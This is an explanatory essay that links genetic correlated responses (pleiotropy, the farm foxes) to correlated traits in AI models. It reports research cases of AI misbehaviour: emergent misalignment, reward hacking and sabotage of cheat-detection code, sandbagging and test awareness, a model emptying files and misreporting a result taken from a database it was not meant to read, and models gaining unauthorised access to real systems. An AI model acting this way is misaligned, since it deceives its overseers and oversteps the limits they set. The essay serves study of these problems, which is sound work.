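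### Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium

Geneticists call the first kind of cause pleiotropy, meaning that one gene affects two or more traits. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) explains that a gene's product may act on several targets or belong to a chemical pathway with several later effects. The second kind is linkage disequilibrium, in which variants of separate genes occur together more or less often than chance would predict. Migration, chance or mating between similar individuals can create such an association, and closeness on a chromosome can preserve it.

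The two causes predict different futures because of recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Recombination can separate the variants of two genes, but it cannot separate two effects of one gene. Let D be the excess frequency of a combination over what chance would give, and let r be the fraction of eggs and sperm in which recombination separates the two genes. If mating is random and nothing selects on the genes, then after t generations:

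Dₜ = D₀(1 − r)ᵗ

For genes on different chromosomes, r is 0.5, so 3 per cent of the association remains after five generations. For genes close enough together that r is 0.01, the association takes 69 generations to halve. A correlation caused by a pleiotropic gene lasts until mutation changes what the gene does or one variant of it replaces the others.

Researchers can separate the two causes directly in a simulation. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* describes a study in which researchers shuffled gene variants at random among 1,000 simulated individuals. This removes linkage disequilibrium, so any remaining covariance comes from pleiotropy. In asexual populations whose environments had changed in a correlated way, pleiotropy produced the positive covariance, and linkage disequilibrium slightly reduced it.

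Co-occurrence can also persist if something keeps rebuilding it. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, studied water fleas, which reproduce both by cloning and by sex. They selected the largest and smallest clones from four lakes, two where sex was common and two where it was rare. Reproductive output and adult growth showed stronger correlated responses where sex was common. If chance linkage had been the cause, the responses should have been weaker there, because sex recombines genes. If pleiotropy had been the cause, they should have been similar in all four lakes. Dudycha and colleagues concluded that selection favoured certain combinations of traits and that sex helped to create them. Similarly, a company whose style guide requires both caution and formality would pair the two in every new model, although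 either could occur alone.

### Counterparts in AI systems

Two traits of an AI system share a mechanism if one change inside the model alters both. They merely co-occur if they come from separate changes that arrived together.

| Cause of the correlation | Invented example | How a developer might separate the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism: a common internal feature | One feature increases both flattery and made-up facts | Alter what the feature affects |
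| Shared mechanism: a general self-description | A model that represents itself as malicious gives bad advice on many subjects | Change what the training examples imply about the model |
| Co-occurrence: shared training data | The polite examples are also the long ones | Add short polite examples |
| Co-occurrence: a developer's habits | One company's models are terse and quick to refuse | Combine its recipe for length with another company's recipe for refusals |
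| Co-occurrence: a common teacher model | Several models copy one chatbot's caveats and its errors | Use different teachers for different traits |

Co-occurrence in the training data can create a shared mechanism in the model. Suppose that in the text a model first learns from, the people who write malicious code also tend to write hostile remarks. The model may come to represent both with a single feature. If it does, a developer who later adds friendly examples of malicious code is working against a feature that already exists.

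### The farm foxes

The best-known example of a correlated response in animals is also one of the most disputed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. He chose the foxes that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. In the usual account, ten generations of selection produced foxes that sought human attention and also had floppy ears, turned-up tails and white patches. Belyaev thought that selecting for behaviour had altered the regulation of several connected systems, which would mean the traits changed together through a shared mechanism.

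A later proposal attributes the correlated traits to the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that give rise to many tissues, including parts of the hormonal and nervous systems involved in fear. *The domestication of the larynx* repeats the claim that selection for tameness alone produced the other traits. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes as an analogy for reinforcement learning.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred them since the 1880s. Those farmers selected for unusual coats, including white spotting, and a photograph shows a Canadian farm fox with white patches and one floppy ear. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to a "domestication syndrome" only if it appears or rises quickly when selection for tameness begins,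 is significantly more common in the selected population, and is more common in the tamer individuals within that population. They found no trait in the foxes that met all three criteria. The frequencies they cite are:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears that stand up late | 0.23% | 0.17% |

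The history shows that selection for tameness did not create these traits from nothing. A correlated response is still possible, because selection can only make a trait more common if some animals already have it. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) reports a related reply from the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who argued that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot disprove its existence.

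Chance is one possible explanation for the increase in white spotting. The population went through at least three bottlenecks in which a few animals founded the next group, so the selected and unselected foxes could differ greatly without any correlated response. Nobody has shown that the tamer foxes within the selected population have more white spots, which would be evidence for a correlated response. In rats bred for tameness, crosses showed that white spotting was not inherited together with low fear. This suggests co-occurrence rather than a shared mechanism, at least in rats.

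The longer breeding season is a better candidate for a shared mechanism. Chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. The case of that fox is useful evidence because both traits changed while its genes stayed the same. The upright tail may not be a separate trait, because foxes raise their tails when excited.

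The choice of control group also affects the result. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) compared 73 skulls from wild foxes and from selected and unselected farmed foxes. The shape difference between wild foxes and either farmed group was about three times the difference between the two farmed groups. Belyaev's selection therefore contributed little to most of the change in skull shape.

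In *Defining the domestication syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues replied that Lord's criteria were too strict and that domesticated animals do share a small core of traits, but agreed that there is little evidence for pleiotropy. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that many of the comparisons behind this core are invalid. One compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which themselves descend from early domestic horses.

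Gleeson and Wilson accept that domestication syndrome exists but attribute it to similar selection on each trait, because captivity changed food supply, predation, competition for mates and stress on mothers in many species. This explanation does not require any link between the traits. Flattery and long answers could likewise occur together in chatbots from unrelated developers without being linked, if raters everywhere reward both.

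An experiment on red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, avoids several problems of the fox experiment. *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross* (Katajamaa and Jensen, 2020) describes how breeders selected one line for low fear of humans and another for high fear over eight generations. They then crossed the lines and let the descendants breed at random, so that recombination could separate the genes. Among 113 third-generation birds, the less fearful ones were still heavier and had smaller brains for their weight. The experiment could not distinguish pleiotropy from close linkage, but it makes it unlikely that fear and weight were correlated only because both had changed by chance in two small populations.

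### Emergent misalignment

The clearest AI counterpart comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. When they asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators or harmful advice, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave none.

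Two controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it when the user requested the code for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text in this second control is nearly identical and only the implied intent differs. The trait that brings broad misalignment with it is therefore something like bad intent, and the flawed code is evidence of that intent.

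Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking, as well as in models trained to reason before answering. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can make only a very simple change to the weights. But if a single mechanism is responsible, it does not fully determine the form of the misalignment, which varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions.

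Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after such training. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made misaligned answers more common, and decreasing it made them less common.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were common to four unrelated kinds of training data and existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing them from the weight updates instead made almost no difference (26.6 per cent). When the researchers added the directions to a model that had received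 no such training, misalignment rose with the dose, up to 45.4 per cent. This increase is less informative than the fall to zero, because pushing any model hard towards a hostile persona would probably produce hostile answers.

It is still unclear why a model learns the broad trait and not the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning converge on a common representation of misalignment because it fits the training examples better and is more stable than a task-specific solution. A general self-description would have this advantage because "I am malicious" is a simpler rule than "I am malicious only when writing code".

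However, the safety traits that fall together do not all depend on one feature. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then used two methods to adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty. These raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above its original level, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of answers were still misaligned. If honesty and alignment depended on the same feature, restoring honesty should also have restored alignment.

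Soubki and colleagues suggest that trait hitchhiking is another route to emergent misalignment, but they did not test for broad misalignment. The route in Betley's experiment differs from the one in their simulation because training never sampled or rewarded answers about dictators. Those answers changed because they depend on weights that the coding examples altered.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a further objection, from Julian Minder and colleagues, that training on narrow data alone is a poor stand-in for full training, which mixes harmful examples with many ordinary ones. The coding experiments show that a shared mechanism exists, but they are weak evidence of how often commercial training would activate it.

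### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure such mechanisms before they cause problems. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it, and recorded its average internal activity in each case. The persona vector for that trait is the difference between the two averages. They computed vectors for malice, sycophancy and making up facts in two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama.

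Fine-tuning on various datasets shifted the models along these vectors. The size of the shift along a vector correlated with the change in the matching trait (0.76 to 0.97) and, less closely, with changes in the other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so the traits changed together, but not completely. Some datasets that contained only mistakes in subjects such as mathematics also increased malice or sycophancy.

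The researchers also intervened on the vector directly. Subtracting it from a finished model's activity weakened the trait but could reduce general ability. Adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. If the added vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training examples, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. These results are evidence that the vector lies on the causal path to the trait, whereas the correlations alone could have come from something else that shifted both.

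### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model trained on a teacher model's text can pick up traits that do not appear in that text, so copying from a teacher is not always a simple case of co-occurrence. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of them, and asked the copy for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Number lists from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

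The effect mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which we can sketch for a student that has the weights the teacher started with. Suppose the teacher's training shifted its weights by ε. Its outputs on number prompts then differ from the student's by about Jε, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A small training step of size η towards these outputs shifts the student's weights by:

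Δ = ηJᵀJε

The dot product of Δ and ε is η|Jε|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has different sensitivities, so the argument does not apply to it. Even with the same starting weights, the argument does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer.

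Researchers now disagree about whether transfer requires teacher and student to have a common origin. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because both models need the same internal structures linking preferences to patterns in the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, the model size and the architecture, and found that transfer did not require teacher and student to share any of them. This experimental counterexample outweighs the theoretical argument, though transfer may still be easier between closely related models.

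What the student learns is also uncertain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that when a teacher loves owls, a student that names owls may have acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much each trait of a teacher raises every other trait in the student, and arranges the results in a "trait-transfer matrix". The matrix resembles G in that it records side effects on traits that nobody chose to pass on, which a developer could miss by testing only whether the student loved owls.

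Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference by training on numbers that the other model generated, has features of both causes. The numbers and the preference are unrelated in meaning, as with co-occurrence, but filtering the text does not separate them because both depend on the same weights, as with a shared mechanism.

### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

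In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar spread during reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards improved its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

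The researchers then changed the instruction for the coding tasks to allow cheating. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, because cheating leads to other misconduct mainly when it implies disobedience. The result resembles Betley's security-course control. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers explicitly request an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not treat it as part of its general character.

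*Inoculation Prompting* (Daniel Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the method. The researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, while instructing it to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the model answered in English but still used capital letters. The instruction had separated two traits that always occurred together in the training data.

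Anthropic's study is limited as evidence about commercial training because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable. Inoculation weakens the correlation between cheating and the other traits but leaves the cheating in place.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

The most direct test is to suppress one internal feature. If both traits disappear, they share a mechanism, at least in part. A developer can also train on examples that show one trait without the other, as breeders separate traits by crossing lines. If the correlation disappears, it came from co-occurrence or from something the old pairing implied. In Soubki and colleagues' hint experiment, for example, the model learned to follow hints only when they were right often enough.

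Selecting in the opposite direction tests whether the second trait is a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Such a side effect would appear whichever way the developer selected, but if either cause links the traits, the second should reverse along with the first. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows why a full reversal is hard to establish. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. When given an instruction that resembled its old coding task, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

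Finally, researchers can repeat the experiment in an unrelated base model, where a correlation that arose by accident in one lineage should not recur. The table shows what these tests have found so far, with a dash where the studies above give no clear result.

| Correlation | Intervene on a feature | Change the pairing | Select the other way | Use an unrelated base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and broad misalignment | Removing the feature prevents misalignment | A harmless purpose breaks the link | Mostly reverses, but can return | Recurs |
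| Malice, sycophancy and invented facts | Vectors change the traits | – | – | Recurs in two families |
| Number lists and a teacher's preference | – | Filtering does not break the link | – | Disputed |
| Cheating on tests and wider misconduct | – | A changed instruction greatly weakens the link | Reverses in conversation, less in other tasks | Recurs in fine-tuning on similar examples |
| Low fear and body weight in junglefowl | – | Survives crossing | Reverses | – |
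| Tameness and white spots | – | Crossing separates them in rats | – | – |

Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a shared mechanism, if we describe the trained trait as harmful intent rather than insecure code. Researchers could also test whether a shared mechanism or co-occurrence explains why models trained to sound warm make more mistakes.

The last test is weaker than it looks, because developers train most base models on much of the same public text. If that text pairs malicious code with malicious talk, unrelated models could each learn to link the two. A stricter test would be to train two small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text edited to remove that pairing, and then fine-tune both on insecure code.

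## Whether safety properties rise with capability

Developers select strongly for capability, so a safety property positively correlated with capability should improve without anyone selecting for it. People who say that better models are safer may mean any of three things, and each implies a different outcome when a developer raises capability and does nothing else.

| Version of the claim | Forecast |
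|---|---|
| Capability causes the safety property | The property improves |
| A third factor, such as developer effort, produces both | The property stays the same |
| The safety test partly measures capability | The score improves more than the property does |

If capability causes a safety property, the two will be hard to separate. If developer effort produces each of them separately, a careless company could build a capable but unsafe model. If the safety test actually measures capability, safety and capability may not be correlated at all. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same test.

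### Reasons to expect a link and reasons to doubt it

A model that misreads an instruction or fails to foresee a consequence can do harm by accident, and more capable models should make such mistakes less often. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that an agent with a better internal model of the world is both more capable and less likely to cause unintended consequences. An agent that plans further ahead may also avoid steps it cannot undo. Customers also select for fewer such mistakes, since a firm is unlikely to keep paying for an agent that deletes the wrong files.

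One argument against a link between safety and capability is that a model can understand a norm without following it. Hendrycks and Mazeika appeal to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. Skill also increases the harm a model can do, either on its own or when someone misuses it. For example, a model that can't write working code can't break into a server, even if it tries.

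These arguments mostly concern different properties, so both sides can be right. As capability rises, accidents should become rarer and hazardous knowledge should become more common, while honesty could improve or worsen.

### The first large measurement

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models with public weights to measure the link between capability and safety. The title is a term for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The models had between half a billion and 180 billion weights and are now several generations old.

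They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They scaled every test to the same average and variance, then used principal component analysis to find the weighting that makes the combined score vary most from model to model. This score, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, they used accuracy in place of the capability score.

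| Property | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Knowing ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy test | −0.668 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.955 |
| | RMS calibration error | 0.201 |
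| Absence of social bias | Three tests | −0.373 to 0.332 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | Three attack methods | −0.428 to −0.284 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −0.875 to −0.811 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the two preference tests are about as closely related to capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined often measure capability.

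The negative WMDP result is unsurprising, because models that know more in general also know more about pathogens and malware. The negative jailbreak results are much weaker. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in 20, and two of the three attack methods fall short of that. The models are not independent either, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. It is safer to conclude that capability gave these models no clear protection against jailbreaks than that it made them more vulnerable.

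### How a safety test comes to measure capability

Calibration is the clearest example. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = E[(accuracy − confidence)²] + E[accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

Here accuracy is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as an accurate model becomes more accurate. A model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 99 per cent confident but right only 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term only, and it hardly correlates with accuracy.

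BBQ, a test of social bias, splits in a similar way. Some of its questions contain enough information to answer them, so they test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.768 with capability. The others leave out that information to test whether the model falls back on a stereotype, and for these the correlation was −0.373. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the first kind as a measure of safety.

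MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversations, also appears to be a poor measure of how well developers have aligned their models with human preferences. Some of the best base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, scored higher on it than many chat models.

Still, a high correlation doesn't show that a test measures only capability, because capability might cause the safety property the test is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues allow for this. If a test measures a real safety property and correlates closely with capability, they expect later models to improve on it anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. For example, a test scored by coin toss would be uncorrelated with capability but useless.

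### Results from newer models

Ren and colleagues' approach still leaves open how much of a rise in a safety score reflects greater safety rather than greater capability. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) answers this for one task, in which models write plans for robots. It scores feasibility (whether a plan would work) separately from safety awareness. Feasibility rose from 0.5 per cent in the Llama model with 3 billion weights to 52.5 per cent in the one with 405 billion, while awareness rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent. Multiplying the two scores gives an expected rate of safe, workable plans of 0.2 per cent for the small model and 27 per cent for the large one. If awareness had not improved, the large model's rate would still be 22 per cent, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from writing plans that work. Across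 18 open models, awareness improved with size about a sixth as fast as feasibility.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, avoids this problem by leaving out the tasks that models failed to carry out. Models that were better at following instructions were usually safer, which is some of the best recent evidence that safety rises with capability. However, the trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the paper gives safety tuning as one likely reason, so developer effort could explain part of the trend.

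Other recent tests found little or no link. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity. Safety on this measure correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with a model's score on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. PropensityBench uses the Arena as a measure of capability. Ren and colleagues had counted it as a test of alignment, but their results justify this use. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, also found weak correlations and large differences between organisations.

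In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores 15 models on scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.71 points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.61 points more capable than Gemini 3 Flash and scored 0.11 points higher on safety. The most capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points less capable.

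Developer effort is easiest to see in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which sends models harmful requests. Safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both perfect scores came entirely from moderation filters, which blocked every attack before it reached the model. A developer could put the same kind of filter in front of a much weaker model.

These results conflict partly because safety is not a single trait. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the safety tests in Ren and colleagues' data with one another. The three jailbreak tests correlated strongly, but many of the other correlations were very low. *DeepSight* (2026) evaluated 14 models for severe risks and found that none came first on more than two of them. DeepSeek-R1 did best on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) and worst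 on WMDP. An estimate of G for capability and safety would therefore need a separate row for each safety property.

Truthfulness shows why this is needed. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. Both can happen because a model can also decline to answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, while its successor gets 70 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15. The successor is more accurate but also states more falsehoods.

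Sycophancy grew with capability among the models Ren and colleagues studied. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it had some concern about sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. But Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, is more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and, according to Anthropic, markedly less sycophantic. The earlier correlation evidently did not prevent a developer from reducing sycophancy while increasing capability.

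Models' hazardous knowledge has kept rising, and developers increasingly rely on controlling access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones. Anthropic released the model with additional biological safeguards.

### Knowing a norm and following it

In Ren and colleagues' ethics tests, more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise what is right, but worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what they do. The researchers suggested that this might reflect a difference between knowledge and behavioural tendencies, but cautioned against relying on that distinction without measuring each new test.

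Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, provides more direct evidence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a user who asked an early version to rewrite some code but forgot to provide the tool for deleting files, which the task required. The model emptied the files instead, and as it did so, an internal feature that Anthropic's researchers associate with guilt over wrongdoing became active. In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database it was not supposed to read. It then reported a range narrow enough to look good but wide enough not to arouse suspicion.

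Such readings of internal activity are fallible, and the final version of the model seems to have behaved better. Transformer also quotes Anthropic as fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no hidden goal. But if the readings are right, more ethical knowledge would not have prevented either act. The model already represented the act as wrong, but its tendency to stop was too weak when finishing the task meant breaking a rule. Testing whether models can say what they ought to do would not detect this weakness.

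### Anthropic's alignment ratings

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, a report on pre-release testing that describes how often the model misbehaved and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that in November 2025 the company claimed Claude Opus 4.5 was the most aligned frontier model so far. The table covers its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the risk rating for Mythos Preview, and Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the latest results.

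| Model (2026) | Behaviour in tests | Risk rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Similar to Opus 4.5, with some increases in misaligned behaviour | – | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, April | Best so far | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Anthropic; Mowshowitz |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low | Anthropic; Anthropic |
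| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | – | Low | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | As good as or better than recent models on most measures | Low | Goel |

Measured behaviour has improved since 2025, but not with every increase in capability. Sonnet 5, from June 2026, fits the idea that capability helps, because it scored better than Sonnet 4.6 and worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 nevertheless rates its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often.

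The risk rating worsened from "very low" to "low", even though the newer models did not do clearly worse in tests. Risk depends on how often a model fails, how many chances it has to fail, and how much harm each failure does. Transformer relays the card's comparison with a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger because the guide can take them to harder places. hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25 per cent to 0.8 per cent over two generations, a reduction by a factor of about 31. Expected harm would still increase if each failure did ten times as much harm and people gave the model four times as many chances to fail. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did use the model more broadly, often with less human involvement.

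The change in rating followed real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A less skilled model could have made the same mistake without gaining access to any system. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases, such as a model working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

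The test results are also in doubt because a capable model may recognise a test and behave better in it, in which case the safety score again partly measures capability. hugobowne, in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, reports that signs of test awareness were about 30 per cent higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, though this came more from how the model phrased refusals than from changes in its reasoning. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness. It adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its blind spots.

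### Alignment by default

Some people expect ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that behave as we want, with little work aimed specifically at safety. This view is often called alignment by default. One argument for it is that more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, so more intelligent AI systems should be too. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, and an alliance with humans would help AI systems handle problems they would face, such as deception and aggression.

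Ren and colleagues list this among several "dubious" intuitive arguments. The correlation in humans comes from a population that shares an evolved psychology and a long upbringing among other people, and correlations between traits often differ between populations. The argument from usefulness also holds only while cooperation benefits the system, and a system that can get what it wants without help would no longer have that reason to cooperate.

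Another argument is that a model that understands well what people dislike will avoid it when told to. This is plausible for everyday requests, and the low rate of destructive actions in recent models supports it. The usual reply is that a system's skills may carry over to new situations more reliably than its aims do. In goal misgeneralisation, for example, a robot that heads for green doors instead of its intended destination may still understand buildings well.

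A related dispute is whether greater intelligence protects AI systems from jailbreaks. Optimists say that a truly intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. Critics answer that attackers improve too, and that optical illusions still fool people despite their intelligence. The perfect scores in AIR-BENCH Live do not settle the dispute, because filters stopped the attacks before they reached the models.

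The strongest argument for alignment by default is that the most capable recent models have often behaved best. In reply, Mowshowitz warns in *Claude Mythos* that a model can look highly aligned without being so. In his later review of Opus 4.8, he argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising.

These models also don't show what happens by default, because developers give their most capable models the most attention. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer and with new methods before releasing them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A fairer test of the default would be an equally capable model with less safety training. Anthropic made such a variant when it evaluated Opus 5.5, and had it plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. The variant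 was more effective at this than Opus 5, so the reduced safety training left the model's skill intact and did not make it refuse.

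## Comparisons across models and within one lineage

Ren and colleagues found correlations between capability and safety by comparing models from many developers. But a developer planning a new version needs to know how its own model's safety will change as capability rises. That relationship can have the opposite sign from the one across developers, because developers differ in more than the capability of their models.

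### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers have each released three versions of a model, and a researcher has scored all nine for capability and safety.

| Developer | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capability 40, safety 80 | Capability 50, safety 75 | Capability 60, safety 70 |
| B | Capability 60, safety 90 | Capability 70, safety 85 | Capability 80, safety 80 |
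| C | Capability 80, safety 100 | Capability 90, safety 95 | Capability 100, safety 90 |

Across the nine models, the correlation between capability and safety is +0.6, and each extra point of capability goes with 0.3 more points of safety. But among each developer's own models, safety fell 5 points for every 10 points that capability rose, so the correlation within each developer is −1. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

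This happens because the pooled covariance of 100 is the sum of +133 between the developers' averages and −33 within developers. The covariance between developers may be positive because Developer C has more money than the others and spends it on both capability and safety. All three developers may use a training method that improves capability but reduces safety, which would explain the negative covariance within developers.

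If B plans a version with a capability of 90, the pooled line predicts a safety score of 91, while B's own record predicts 75. C already has a model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 95, but B will not acquire C's safety methods by matching its capability. The pooled correlation could also be negative while safety improved in every lineage, if the least careful developers had the most capable models.

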